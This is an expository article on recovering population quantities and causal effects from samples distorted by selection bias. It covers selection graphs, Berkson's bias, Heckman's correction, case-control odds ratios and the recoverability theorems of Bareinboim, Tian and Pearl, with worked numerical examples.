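# Recovering causal effects from samples distorted by selection bias

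## Selected samples, causal graphs and what it means to recover a quantity

Selection bias is a distortion that arises when the chance that a unit (a person, a firm, a hospital record) enters a data set depends on the variables under study. In a standard example, an analyst wants to know whether a job-training programme raises earnings and asks people what they earn, but those with higher incomes report them more often. Both *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) and *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* (Bareinboim and Tian, 2015) use this example.

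Suppose that half of a population has high earnings, and that 80 per cent of high earners and 40 per cent of the others reply to a survey. Two thirds of the replies then come from high earners. The estimated share of high earners will vary around two thirds with 600 replies and be almost exactly two thirds with 600 million, but the right answer is one half. More data reduce sampling error but not this bias, because every additional reply is selected in the same way.

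Filters of this kind are common. People who volunteer for large biobanks tend to be healthier and better off than the population they are supposed to represent (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification*). *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2019) lists several examples from economics: seat belt effectiveness estimated only from fatal crashes, house prices that come only from recently sold homes, and police records that contain only the people officers decided to stop.

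The obvious remedy for selection bias is to collect a better sample, but this is often impossible. Since 2012, the computer scientists Elias Bareinboim, Jin Tian, Judea Pearl and Juan Correa have studied which facts about the whole population an analyst can still compute from the distorted sample, and by what formula, if she knows roughly what drives selection. To state this question precisely, they represented selection with notation from the theory of causal graphs.

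### The selection variable

Write S for a yes/no variable with S = 1 if a unit is in the data set and S = 0 if it is not, and V for all the other variables. The population follows a distribution P(v). The analyst sees the selected data, which follow P(v | S=1), the distribution among the units that got in. Qiu and colleagues define selection bias simply as the case where the two differ. By Bayes' rule,

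P(v | S=1) = P(v) · P(S=1 | v) / P(S=1).

If every kind of unit has the same chance of entry, the last two factors cancel and the sample distribution matches the population's. If the chances differ but the analyst knows them, she can divide them out. Usually she does not know them; nobody has a table of how often people at each salary level disclose their salary, for example. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore require only qualitative knowledge of which variables affect which, including S. They do not need the entry probabilities or assumptions about the shape of the relationships, such as linearity or normal errors.

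### Causal graphs and d-separation

A causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. In X → Y, training X affects earnings Y. The variables with arrows into Y are its parents, those further upstream are its ancestors, and those downstream are its descendants. Arrows never form a loop. The graph represents a set of equations, which need not be specified, where each variable is a function of its parents and a background factor. The background factor of earnings, U_Y, is everything else that affects them. Drawings normally omit background factors. An unmeasured factor that affects two measured variables is called a hidden common cause and is drawn as a two-headed arrow, X ↔ Y.

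Most of the assumptions in a causal graph are expressed by its missing arrows. Leaving out an arrow from X to Y means assuming that X has no direct effect on Y for anyone, while including it only allows for an effect.

Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, formed a selection graph by adding S to the causal graph as a node, with an arrow into S from every variable that affects inclusion. For the training programme, the selection graph is X → Y → S if only earnings affect who reports. For a simple random sample, S has no arrows. S may also share a hidden common cause with another variable. For example, conscientiousness might raise both a person's pay and the chance that she returns the form. *Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Sample Selection Bias* (2025) includes this possibility in its definition.

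A rule called d-separation translates the graph into statements about probability. In the chain X → M → Y and the fork X ← M → Y, X and Y are generally associated, but they are independent among units with the same value of M. A collider is a variable with two arrows pointing into it on a path, such as C in X → C ← Y. Here X and Y are independent, but conditioning on C generally makes them associated.

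Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, a textbook for epidemiologists, illustrate this with a surgical operation and a genetic variant, each of which affects the risk of death while neither affects the other. Among all patients, knowing who had the operation doesn't help predict who carries the variant. Among those who died it does, since a patient who died despite a helpful operation is more likely to have had another risk factor. But if the operation and the variant affect death through entirely separate mechanisms, such as a tumour and a heart attack, they remain independent among the survivors. So conditioning on a collider always creates an association in at least one of the groups it defines, but not necessarily in all of them.

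The general rule covers paths of any length, where a path is any run of arrows regardless of direction. A set of variables Z blocks a path in either of two cases:

- Z contains a variable on the path that is not a collider there.
- The path has a collider such that neither it nor any of its descendants is in Z.

If Z blocks every path between X and Y, then Z d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z in every distribution that fits the graph. If some path stays open, they are dependent in at least one such distribution. An example from Hünermund and Bareinboim is the graph A → D ← B → C with a further arrow D → E. A and C are independent because the collider D blocks the only path between them. They become dependent given D, or given its effect E. They are independent again given both D and B, because B is a fork and conditioning on it blocks the path.

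Anyone who works with selected data has already conditioned on S = 1. If treatment X and outcome Y both affect entry into the sample, S is a collider on X → S ← Y, and the sample contains an association that the population lacks.

In the training example, X → Y → S, selection also distorts the comparison between trained and untrained people, even though no arrow runs from X to S. Bareinboim and colleagues attribute this to a "virtual collider". The programme X and the background factor U_Y both affect earnings Y, so Y is a collider between them, and S is its descendant. Conditioning on S therefore links training to the background factor. An untrained person who appears in the data probably earns well, and so probably has some other advantage, such as experience or contacts. Because the untrained people in the sample tend to have more of these advantages than untrained people in general, comparing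 trained people with them makes the programme look less useful than it is.

### Interventions and confounding

A policy-maker wants to know the causal effect P(y | do(x)), the distribution of Y if X were set to x for everyone in the population. The operation do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x, which corresponds to deleting every arrow into X in the graph. P(y | do(x)) generally differs from P(y | x), the distribution of Y among those with X = x, because of confounding, the distortion that common causes of treatment and outcome produce.

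Let Z stand for motivation, with arrows Z → X and Z → Y. Suppose that half of the population is motivated, that 80 per cent of motivated people and 20 per cent of the others enrol in the programme, and that 60 per cent of motivated people and 20 per cent of the others have high earnings, whether they enrol or not. The programme has no effect on earnings, yet 52 per cent of those who enrolled have high earnings against 28 per cent of those who did not, because motivated people are more likely to enrol.

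The cure is adjustment, which means computing the effect within strata of Z and averaging over the distribution of Z in the population:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

Here the adjustment formula gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 with the programme and the same without it. Pearl's backdoor criterion determines which variables to adjust for. A backdoor path is a path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X, such as X ← Z → Y. The formula holds if the set Z contains no descendant of X and blocks all backdoor paths, and such a set is called admissible. Adjusting for more covariates can introduce bias. Hünermund and Bareinboim discuss the effect of a college degree on earnings, where occupation depends on the degree and also shares hidden causes with earnings. Occupation is then a collider, and adjusting for it creates a spurious association between degree and earnings.

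Backdoor adjustment is a special case of the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl published in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(·). Each has a d-separation test attached, which the analyst runs in a graph with certain arrows deleted. In words:

1. She may add or drop an observed variable if, after the interventions already made, it is independent of the outcome given everything else in the expression.
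2. She may exchange setting a variable to a value for merely observing that value if no open backdoor path leads from the variable to the outcome.
3. She may add or drop an intervention altogether if it has no way of influencing the outcome, given everything else in the expression.

If an analyst can use these rules to rewrite P(y | do(x)) without any do(·), she can estimate it from ordinary observational data. With selected data, each probability in the final formula must also either be conditional on S = 1, because that is all she observes, or come from external data, meaning unbiased population data on some of the variables, for example from a census.

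### What randomisation repairs and what it leaves

An experimenter who assigns treatment by coin toss actually removes the arrows into X, and with them all confounding, but leaves the arrows into S in place. Even a perfectly randomised trial can therefore suffer from selection bias. Bareinboim and Tian stress that either bias can occur without the other, so confounding can also be present in a perfectly random sample of a population.

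Hernán and Robins invent a small trial of the second sort. Researchers randomly assign 60 people, half to meals with wasabi and half to meals without. After a year 17 people in each group have died, so the risk ratio is 1. But many participants drop out, more often if they have heart disease or eat wasabi. The investigator can follow only 9 people in the wasabi group, of whom 4 died, and 22 in the other, of whom 11 died. She computes a risk ratio of (4/9)/(11/22) = 0.89, so wasabi seems to prevent death.

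An even simpler example shows how large the distortion can be. Suppose a coin toss decides the treatment X, and the outcome Y is 1 with probability 1/2 whatever the treatment, so the true effect is zero. Units with X = 0 and Y = 0 enter the data with probability 0.2, and all others with probability 0.8.

| Unit | Share of population | Chance of entry | Share that enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| X=1, Y=1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
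| X=1, Y=0 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| X=0, Y=1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| X=0, Y=0 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 |

In the sample, P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.20/0.40 = 0.5 and P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.20/0.25 = 0.8. The treatment has no effect, yet it seems to lower the probability that Y=1 by 0.3. Even perfect randomisation would not have prevented this.

The size of the error depends on how the chance of entering the sample varies with X and Y. If the four chances in the table had been 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, in that order, the sample would have shown P(Y=1) = 2/3 in both groups, which overstates the probability of the outcome but correctly shows no effect. The sample still shows no effect because each chance is the product of one factor for X and one for Y, the same kind of coincidence that keeps the operation and the gene independent among survivors. A graph cannot represent such coincidences, so an open path shows that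 bias is possible but not how large it is.

Authors disagree about how broadly to define "selection bias". *A structural approach to selection bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) defines it as conditioning on a common effect of two variables, one of which is the treatment or a cause of the treatment, and the other the outcome or a cause of the outcome. The broader definition of Qiu and colleagues does not require such a common effect, or collider. Their example is a government that opens free fitness centres and measures the benefit through a long, digital-only health survey, which mainly well-off people complete. If the centres raise the chance of good health by 0.05 for the well-off half of the country and by 0.25 for the other half, the average gain is 0.15. But if 90 per cent of respondents are well off, the survey will show a gain of only 0.07, even when centres are allotted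 at random. This is the true effect among respondents, but the government needs the effect in the whole country. The broader definition suits the question of recovery better because it covers cases like this one, where the sample gives the wrong answer for the population without a collider.

### Recoverability

In the null example, the sample shows an apparent effect of −0.3, and no method can tell from the sample alone that the true effect is zero. A second world, in which the true effect is −0.3, produces the same data. A coin toss again decides X, but the treatment lowers the probability that Y = 1 from 0.8 to 0.5. Entry depends only on the treatment, with treated units entering with probability 0.8 and untreated ones with probability 0.5. The share of the population that enters with X = 1 and Y = 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the share with X = 1 and Y = 0 is the same. With X = 0 and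 Y = 1 it is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.20, and with X = 0 and Y = 0 it is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05. These are the same four numbers as in the table.

Both worlds fit the same selection graph, with arrows X → Y, X → S and Y → S, because an arrow allows an influence without requiring one. They also produce identical data, however many units the analyst collects, but the effect is zero in one and −0.3 in the other. Any method that uses only the data and the graph must return the same answer in both worlds, so it must be wrong in at least one.

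The formal definition generalises this. Bareinboim and colleagues state it for conditional probabilities, and Bareinboim and Tian for causal effects. Given a selection graph, a quantity Q is recoverable from selected data if, for every two models that fit the graph,

P₁(v | S=1) = P₂(v | S=1) > 0 implies Q₁ = Q₂.

When external data on some variables T are available, the definition requires the two models to agree on Q only if they also agree on P(t). The ">0" condition requires overlap, meaning that every relevant kind of unit has some chance of being observed. If untrained low earners never report, the sample contains no data on them and the definition does not apply.

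To prove that Q is not recoverable, one gives a pair of models like the two worlds above. A proof that Q is recoverable derives a formula for it from selected data. If entry depends on treatment alone, the graph is Y ← X → S, and X blocks the only path between Y and S. Y is then independent of S given X, so P(y | x) = P(y | x, S=1) and the comparison in the sample is already correct. Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2014 that without external data a conditional probability is recoverable only when such an independence holds.

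Recoverability depends on the graph. If the analyst knew that the treatment has no effect on entry, the arrow X → S would be missing and the second world above would be ruled out. The effect would still not be recoverable, because other pairs of models agree on the selected data but differ in the effect. Knowledge about the shape of the distributions can also rule out models, and Qiu and colleagues use it to recover average effects that cannot be recovered from the graph alone. A wrong graph can yield a wrong formula, with no sign of the error in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues concede that requiring a graph is demanding, but reply that any procedure for undoing selection relies on the same knowledge, openly or not. The two worlds support this, since an analyst could not determine from the sample which one she is in.

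A method is sound if every formula it returns equals the target in every model that fits the graph. It is complete if its failure proves that no method can succeed without further assumptions. Backdoor adjustment is sound but incomplete as a general method, because in some graphs no set of covariates is admissible and the do-calculus still finds a formula. The do-calculus is sound and complete for causal effects in data without selection.

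Completeness also depends on what the method takes as input. Chen and Mooij (2026), in *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*, consider an analyst who has only a partial graph, learned from data, that represents a family of causal graphs. Their algorithm is complete in that it fails only if the effect among the selected cannot be computed for at least one graph in the family. It may therefore fail even when the effect can be computed for the true graph.

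### Different targets, different answers

Whether recovery is possible depends on what the analyst wants to recover. A predictive model estimates P(y | x), the distribution of an outcome given features, while a ministry planning a national programme needs P(y | do(x)). Under selection bias, the causal quantity is not always the harder of the two to recover.

In the graph S ← Z → X ← W → Y with an additional arrow X → Y, a variant of which appears in the 2014 paper, P(y | x) is not recoverable. For example, W could be schooling, which affects both enrolment in the programme (X) and earnings (Y), and Z could be living near the job centre, which affects both enrolment and the chance that the survey reaches a person (S). Conditioning on enrolment, a collider, links Z to W and thereby S to Y. Among enrolled people, the sample contains too many who live nearby, and they needed less of a push from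 their schooling to enrol.

The causal effect is recoverable nonetheless. Without conditioning on X the collider blocks the path between W and S, so schooling has the same distribution in the sample as in the population. And once the analyst holds both X and W fixed, no open path between Y and S remains. Adjustment for schooling therefore works on the selected data alone:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(y | x, w, S=1) P(w | S=1).

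Conversely, P(y | x) can be recoverable when the causal effect is not. This happens when treatment and outcome have a hidden common cause and only the treatment affects entry into the sample. Confounding prevents recovery of the causal effect here, and would do so even without selection bias.

The third target is the effect among the selected, which in the fitness survey is the gain of 0.07 for the respondents. Because the centres were allotted at random and did not affect who entered the survey, we can estimate this number directly from the selected data, while the national figure of 0.15 requires external data on income. Mathur and Shpitser (2024), in *Simple graphical rules for assessing selection bias*, show that even this target can mean two things when the treatment changes who is selected. If a workplace programme persuades some employees to stay, "the effect on current employees"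 may mean the effect on the people who work there now, or a comparison between the staff the firm would have with the programme and the staff it would have without it.

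## Early partial answers: hospital patients, wages and odds ratios, 1946 to 2012

Doctors and economists encountered selection bias decades before anyone drew a selection graph. Hospital records were a convenient source of data on the causes of disease because the patients had already been examined. Joseph Berkson, a physician and statistician at the Mayo Clinic, warned in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data* (1946) that two unrelated diseases can look associated among inpatients. His example, according to the online Catalog of Bias, was gallbladder disease as a possible cause of diabetes.

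### Two diseases in one hospital

Suppose that 10 per cent of 100,000 people have gallbladder disease and 10 per cent have diabetes, independently of each other. Gallbladder disease brings a person to hospital with probability 0.2 and diabetes with probability 0.1. Everyone also has a 0.05 probability of going to hospital for some other reason. Someone with both diseases therefore goes to hospital with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.316.

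| Person has | People | Chance of admission | Inpatients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 1,000 | 0.316 | 316 |
| Gallbladder disease only | 9,000 | 0.240 | 2,160 |
| Diabetes only | 9,000 | 0.145 | 1,305 |
| Neither | 81,000 | 0.050 | 4,050 |

Among inpatients with gallbladder disease, 13 per cent have diabetes, compared with 24 per cent of other inpatients. This is because a patient without gallbladder disease must be in hospital for something else, which could be diabetes. Admission is a collider between the two diseases. A researcher with only these records might wrongly conclude that gallbladder disease protects against diabetes.

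The odds ratio is a convenient measure of this distortion. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a value of 1 means no association. From a table of counts, it is the product of one diagonal divided by the product of the other. Among these inpatients it is (316 × 4,050)/(2,160 × 1,305) = 0.45, while in the population it is 1. Now write s_xy for the chance that a person with X = x and Y = y enters the sample. Each count in the sample is the population count times its own s, so

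OR in the sample = OR in the population × (s₁₁ · s₀₀)/(s₁₀ · s₀₁).

The bias can also go in the other direction. Researchers often compare inpatients who have the disease being studied with inpatients who have another complaint. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* describes this comparison using three admission rates: h_d for the disease, h_e for the comparison complaint and h_c for the suspected cause. If the rates combine as in the table, hospital data multiply the odds that a diseased patient was exposed by (h_d + h_c − h_d·h_c)/h_d. For comparison patients, h_e replaces h_d in this factor. With h_d = 0.1, h_e = 0.5 and h_c = 0.2, the factors are 2.8 and 1.2, so a harmless exposure seems to more than double the odds of disease. The bias disappears if h_d = h_e, or if the exposure never brings anyone to hospital.

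Nobody demonstrated Berkson's bias in real patients until Roberts, Spitzer and colleagues (1978) did so in *An empirical demonstration of Berkson's bias*. They used household surveys in which random samples of the general population reported both their illnesses and their hospital stays. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, reprints two of the comparisons. Among all 2,784 people, the odds ratio between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement was 1.06. Among the 257 who had been in hospital in the previous six months, it was 4.06. Of the 17 people with both conditions, 5 (29 per cent) had been in hospital, compared with 7 to 10 per cent in the groups with one condition or neither. For allergic or metabolic disease and fatigue, the odds ratio was 1.89 in the whole population sample and 0.37 among those who had been in hospital.

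These distortions are large, but they are based on very few people. The odds ratio of 0.37 depends on a single patient with both conditions. If there had been three, it would have been 1.10.

In a passage that Sackett quotes, Berkson wrote that any correction for the bias would require data "which would themselves answer the primary question". In later terminology, the association in the population is not recoverable from hospital records alone. Later researchers got around this by making stronger assumptions or by estimating a less informative quantity.

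### Heckman's correction for missing wages

The economist James Heckman made stronger assumptions in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979). Suppose an analyst wants to know how schooling affects the wage that employers would offer a person. As Hünermund and Bareinboim note, she observes wages only for people who have jobs. Heckman's model has an outcome equation for the log wage offer w and a selection equation for having a job:

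w = a + b·x + u

S = 1 if c + d·x + e·z + v > 0.

Here x is schooling, z is something else that affects whether a person works, such as having small children, and u and v are unmeasured factors. If ambition, for example, raises both the wage offer and the inclination to work, u and v are correlated. People with jobs then tend to have high v and therefore high u.

Heckman assumed that u and v follow a joint normal distribution in which v has variance 1. Let σ be the standard deviation of u, ρ the correlation between u and v, and k = c + d·x + e·z. A person works if v > −k. The average of v among such people is φ(k)/Φ(k), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ(k) is the area to the left of k, which is also the share of people with this k who work. Since u rises on average by ρσ for each unit of v,

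E[w | x, z, S=1] = a + b·x + ρσ·λ(k), with λ(k) = φ(k)/Φ(k).

The function λ is the inverse Mills ratio. It is close to zero for people who are almost certain to work and grows as work becomes less likely. An ordinary regression of wages on schooling leaves this term out, so Heckman could treat selection bias as a case of an omitted variable. His estimator puts the term back in two steps:

1. Using everyone, with or without a job, the analyst fits a probit model (a regression for yes/no outcomes based on the normal distribution) of having a job on x and z. She then computes λ for each worker.
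2. Using only the workers, she regresses wages on x and λ. The coefficient on x estimates b, and the coefficient on λ estimates ρσ.

The first step requires x and z for people without jobs too, so the method relies on external data. Only the wages are missing.

Suppose two groups have the same schooling and the same average log wage offer of 3.0, but differ in z, so that 50 per cent of one group and 16 per cent of the other have jobs. If ρσ = 0.3, the values of λ are 0.80 and 1.53, and the average log wages among the workers are 3.24 and 3.46, so the second group seems to earn 24 per cent more. If the analyst is sure that z has no effect on wage offers, she can attribute the whole gap of 0.22 to selection. Dividing it by the difference in λ, 0.73, gives ρσ = 0.3, and subtracting 0.3 × 0.80 from 3.24 gives the correct average log wage offer of 3.0.

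This calculation depends on the normal distribution. If v had a uniform distribution with the same variance, and u still rose in proportion to v, the average v among workers would be 0.87 and 1.46 in the two groups. The same wages and employment rates would then imply an average offer of 2.92, which is about 8 per cent lower in money terms. Both distributions fit the observed wages and employment rates perfectly. Bareinboim and colleagues describe this reliance on linearity and normality as the drawback of Heckman's method.

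Economists had the more practical complaint that the method's estimates become very unstable without z. In theory z is not needed, because λ is a curve while schooling enters the wage equation as a straight line, but λ is nearly straight over the range that matters. As the share of people with jobs rises from 16 to 84 per cent, λ falls from 1.53 to 0.29, and a straight line between these two points is never off by more than 0.11. The second regression then contains two explanatory variables, schooling and λ, that are almost copies of each other. In simulations by Manning, Duan and Rogers for *Monte Carlo Evidence on the Choice between Sample Selection and Two-Part Models* (1987), a simpler model with no correction term performed well against Heckman's, even when the data came from a selection model.

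Leung and Yu replied in *On the choice between sample selection and two-part models* (1996) that the design of such simulations had created the near-copies. In their own simulations each method had its merits, and they advised analysts to check for the problem before choosing. In practice the best protection is a good z, a variable that affects whether people work but not what they are offered. Such variables are rare. Small children might also lower a mother's wage offers, for instance if she has lost years of experience. With a good z that takes many values, an analyst can even replace λ with a flexible function of the probability of working and drop the assumption of a normal distribution. But this method recovers a, the average offer, only if nearly everyone in some group works.

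### Why the odds ratio survives selection on the outcome

Epidemiologists settled for a less informative quantity, the odds ratio. When a disease is rare, a random sample contains hardly any patients, so they use case-control studies, which deliberately select on the outcome. They recruit people who have the disease (cases) and a sample of those who do not (controls), and compare how common the exposure was in each group.

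If entry depends only on the outcome, exposed and unexposed cases have the same chance of entry, so s₁₁ = s₀₁. The same is true of non-cases, so s₁₀ = s₀₀. The factor (s₁₁ · s₀₀)/(s₁₀ · s₀₁) is then 1, and the odds ratio in the sample equals the odds ratio in the population. Bareinboim and Pearl cite the statistician Jerome Cornfield for this result, which dates from a 1951 paper on cancers of the lung, breast and cervix.

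Suppose 100,000 exposed people have a risk of 2 per cent, 100,000 unexposed people have a risk of 1 per cent, and a study includes all the cases and 1 per cent of the non-cases.

| Group | Cases | Non-cases | Share who are cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population, exposed | 2,000 | 98,000 | 2% |
| Population, unexposed | 1,000 | 99,000 | 1% |
| Sample, exposed | 2,000 | 980 | 67.1% |
| Sample, unexposed | 1,000 | 990 | 50.3% |

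The odds ratio is (2,000 × 99,000)/(98,000 × 1,000) = 2.02 in the population and (2,000 × 990)/(980 × 1,000) = 2.02 in the sample. The risks themselves change, so the risk ratio falls from 2 in the population to 1.34 in the sample, and the risk difference grows from 1 percentage point to 17. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that P(y | x) is not recoverable in this situation.

The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio here only because the disease is rare. With risks of 40 and 20 per cent, the risk ratio would still be 2 but the odds ratio would be 2.67. If c is the odds ratio and p the risk among the exposed, then

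risk ratio = c + (1 − c)·p.

Since p is between 0 and 1, the risk ratio is between 1 and c. So if a case-control study finds an odds ratio of 2.02, then, apart from sampling error, exposed people have a higher risk than unexposed people, but at most 2.02 times as high.

To get further, the analyst needs external data. Bareinboim and Pearl point out that it is enough to know P(x), the share of the population that is exposed. In the example this is 0.5. Because entry depends only on the outcome, the sample gives the correct share of exposed people among cases, 0.6667, and among non-cases, 0.4975. If π is the unknown share of cases in the population, then

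0.5 = 0.6667·π + 0.4975·(1 − π),

so π = 0.015. The risk among the exposed is then 0.6667 × 0.015/0.5 = 2 per cent, as it should be. But the calculation relies on the difference between 0.5 and 0.4975. With 1,970 non-cases in the study, the standard error of the second number is about 0.011, more than four times this difference. A quantity can be recoverable and still be impossible to estimate usefully from a study of realistic size. If the analyst knows π from a disease register, she avoids this problem.

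*A potential outcomes approach to selection bias* (Kenah, 2021) describes two conditions, either of which prevents selection bias. Under the cohort condition, selection is independent of the outcome among people with the same treatment and covariates, and the sample gives correct risks. Under the case-control condition, selection is independent of treatment among people with the same outcome and covariates, and the sample gives correct odds ratios only. A case-control study with hospital controls can violate both conditions, because the exposure can also lead to hospital admission.

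An odds ratio for the whole population may also be identifiable when the causal effect within the selected population is not. According to *Graphical tools for detection and control of selection bias with multiple exposures* (2024), Sjölander showed in 2023 that causal effects within the selected population are not identifiable when the outcome influences selection.

### One structure behind many biases

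By the end of the 1970s epidemiologists had named many biases. Sackett's list contained 35 that arise in sampling and measurement. In 2004 Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins argued that many of the sampling biases, including Berkson's, have the same structure because they all arise from conditioning on a common effect, which is how they defined selection bias.

One of their examples is a case-control study of oestrogen and heart attacks whose controls are women with hip fractures. Oestrogen protects against fractures, so these controls include too few oestrogen users, and the drug looks more dangerous than it is. The same structure appears in cohort studies whose participants drop out because of both the treatment and their health, and in studies that rely on volunteers.

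Analysts can use this classification to identify which variables to worry about. Kenah proved that if selection opens a non-causal path of this kind between treatment and outcome, and no measured variable that is unaffected by treatment blocks it, both the cohort condition and the case-control condition fail. The odds ratio is therefore not a general solution in these cases either. Hernán and colleagues proposed correcting the bias by weighting, which requires estimating each person's chance of selection.

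Selection variables had appeared in causal graphs earlier, in work on the different problem of learning an unknown graph from the independences in data. In *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (1995) gave each measured variable its own selection variable, equal to 1 if its value is recorded. With only two measured variables, A and B, an association in the sample does not show whether A causes B, B causes A, they have a hidden common cause, or both affect selection. With more variables, some patterns of independence rule out every graph in which A does not cause B.

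Spirtes and colleagues showed that FCI, an existing algorithm for data with hidden common causes, remains correct under selection bias if one reads its output more cautiously. They assumed that the same causal graph holds inside and outside the sample and every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, not from numerical coincidence. Their method can establish that a causal path exists, but not how large the effect is.

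### The graphical condition of 2012

Bareinboim and Pearl started from a known graph and asked exactly when the odds ratio survives. Suppose the graph contains the arrow X → Y, and let C be a set of measured covariates that the treatment does not affect, such as age and sex. C may be empty. The odds ratio between X and Y given C is recoverable from selected data if and only if there is a set Z of measured variables that meets two conditions:

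1. S is independent of X given Y, Z and C, or S is independent of Y given X, Z and C.
2. The variables in Z can stand in an order where each is independent of X given Y, C and the variables before it, or independent of Y given X, C and the variables before it.

The formula is then OR(Y, X | C) = OR(Y, X | C, Z, S=1).

Both conditions contain an "or" because the odds ratio is symmetric, meaning it is the same whether one compares the odds of disease between exposure groups or the odds of exposure between disease groups. Condition 1 lets the analyst drop the conditioning on S = 1, as in a case-control study. This leaves an odds ratio within strata of Z, and condition 2 lets the analyst remove the variables in Z one at a time, starting with the last.

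The job-training graph X → Y → S passes with Z empty, because X is independent of S given Y. Suppose the programme raises the chance of high earnings from 40 to 60 per cent, and 80 per cent of high earners and 40 per cent of the others reply to the survey. Among respondents, 57 per cent of untrained and 75 per cent of trained people have high earnings. The difference is 18 points among respondents and 20 in the full population, but the odds ratio is 2.25 in both groups.

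A harder example comes from a 1970s dispute over whether oestrogen (X) causes endometrial cancer (Y), a cancer of the lining of the womb. Oestrogen can cause bleeding (W), and women who bleed are more likely to see a doctor, who may then find a cancer that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Sackett reports figures that Horwitz and Feinstein collected at one institution in 1978. The odds ratio between oestrogen and this cancer was 9.8 in a tumour registry and 1.7 among women who had all undergone one of two procedures for examining the womb.

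Bareinboim and Pearl draw the graph with arrows X → Y, X → W, W → S and Y → S. Here Z = {W} passes. S is independent of X given Y and W, and W is independent of Y given X, so

OR(Y, X) = OR(Y, X | W) = OR(Y, X | W, S=1).

The analyst can compare oestrogen users with non-users among the women in the data who bled, and the resulting odds ratio holds for all women. Unlike adjustment for confounding, this requires no averaging over W, because the odds ratio is the same in each stratum.

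However, the example passes only because the graph has no arrow from cancer to bleeding, but endometrial cancer does cause bleeding. With the arrow Y → W added, W depends directly on both X and Y, so neither half of condition 2 holds and the odds ratio is not recoverable. The analyst can still compute the odds ratio among women who bled, but it has no causal meaning. Bleeding in a woman who takes oestrogen may come from the drug, while bleeding in a woman who doesn't take it must have another cause, so the two groups are not comparable.

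The simplest graph that fails the condition is X → S ← Y with the arrow X → Y. The two worlds of the previous section fit this graph and produce the same data, but the odds ratio is 1 in one world and 0.25 in the other. The "only if" half of the theorem means that such a pair of models exists for every graph that fails the condition.

To find a suitable Z, Bareinboim and Pearl give a procedure that starts with the measured ancestors of S that are not ancestors of Y. It takes the variable furthest downstream and tests whether it is independent of X given Y and the remaining variables, or of Y given X and the remaining variables. If so, it removes that variable and continues with the next. If not, it searches for additional variables, unaffected by the treatment, that would make the test succeed, and checks at the end that it can remove these too. *A simple criterion for controlling selection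 bias* (2013), by Eunice Yuh-Jie Chen and Pearl, replaced this search. If the graph contains certain paths, the odds ratio is not recoverable. Otherwise, a single d-separation test determines whether it is recoverable.

With confounding, the odds ratio is causal only if C also satisfies the backdoor criterion, and the analyst then obtains a separate causal odds ratio for each value of C. She cannot average these to get the odds ratio for the population. Suppose treatment raises the chance of recovery from 20 to 50 per cent among the old and from 50 to 80 per cent among the young, and each group is half of the population. The odds ratio is 4 in both groups. Overall, the chance rises from 35 to 65 per cent, which gives an odds ratio of 3.45. To compute 3.45, she needs the actual risks, but selection on the outcome has distorted the risks in her sample.

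### Instrumental variables

Bareinboim and Pearl also found a way to recover the risks themselves, using instrumental variables, which affect the treatment but have no other connection with the outcome. For example, in a trial where some participants ignore their assignment, the assignment is an instrument for the treatment they actually take. The method allows treatment and outcome to both affect entry into the data, and to have a hidden common cause.

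The method generalises the calculation with P(x) above. Suppose that the instrument Z affects selection only through X and Y. Then P(z | x, y) is the same in the sample as in the population, and

P(z) = Σ_{x,y} P(z | x, y, S=1) · P(x, y).

If the analyst knows P(z) for the population, for example because she assigned Z herself, this is a system of linear equations, one for each value of z. The unknowns are the population probabilities P(x, y). If the treatment and outcome are both yes/no, there are four unknowns, so she needs an instrument with four values or two yes/no instruments. If the equations are linearly independent, she can solve them and obtain the distribution P(x, y, z), free of selection bias.

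She still can't compute the causal effect exactly because of the hidden common cause, but she can now bound it by applying existing formulas to P(x, y, z), as if there had been no selection.

Bareinboim and Pearl call the result surprising, since one would expect confounding to make selection bias harder to remove. The method needs confounding because its equations are independent only if the instrument remains associated with the outcome among people with the same treatment. For a valid instrument, this happens only if treatment and outcome have a hidden common cause, which makes treatment a collider between that cause and the instrument.

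The result assumes unlimited data. With a finite sample, small errors in P(z | x, y, S=1) become large errors in P(x, y) if the equations are nearly dependent, as in the case-control example. Bareinboim and Pearl aimed to show that recovery is possible in principle and left estimation to later work. They did suggest choosing the probabilities that come closest to satisfying all the equations, subject to each being between 0 and 1 and their sum being 1.

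## When a conditional probability can be recovered: the 2014 theorems

A doctor who wants to know how likely a patient is to fall ill, or a ministry that wants to know what share of trained people earn well, needs the probability P(y | x), not just an odds ratio. In 2014 Bareinboim and colleagues worked out when an analyst can recover this probability, first from selected data alone and then with external data as well. Their paper won the best paper award at that year's AAAI, a major artificial intelligence conference.

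P(y | x) describes an association, so confounding is no obstacle to recovering it. X can be several variables, and they need not cause Y. The results therefore also apply to predictive models, which a later section covers.

### One test for selected data

By Theorem 1 of the paper, P(y | x) is recoverable from selected data alone if and only if X d-separates Y from S in the selection graph. In that case it equals P(y | x, S=1), the proportion in the sample. So if the sample proportion is wrong, no formula can correct it from the selected data alone.

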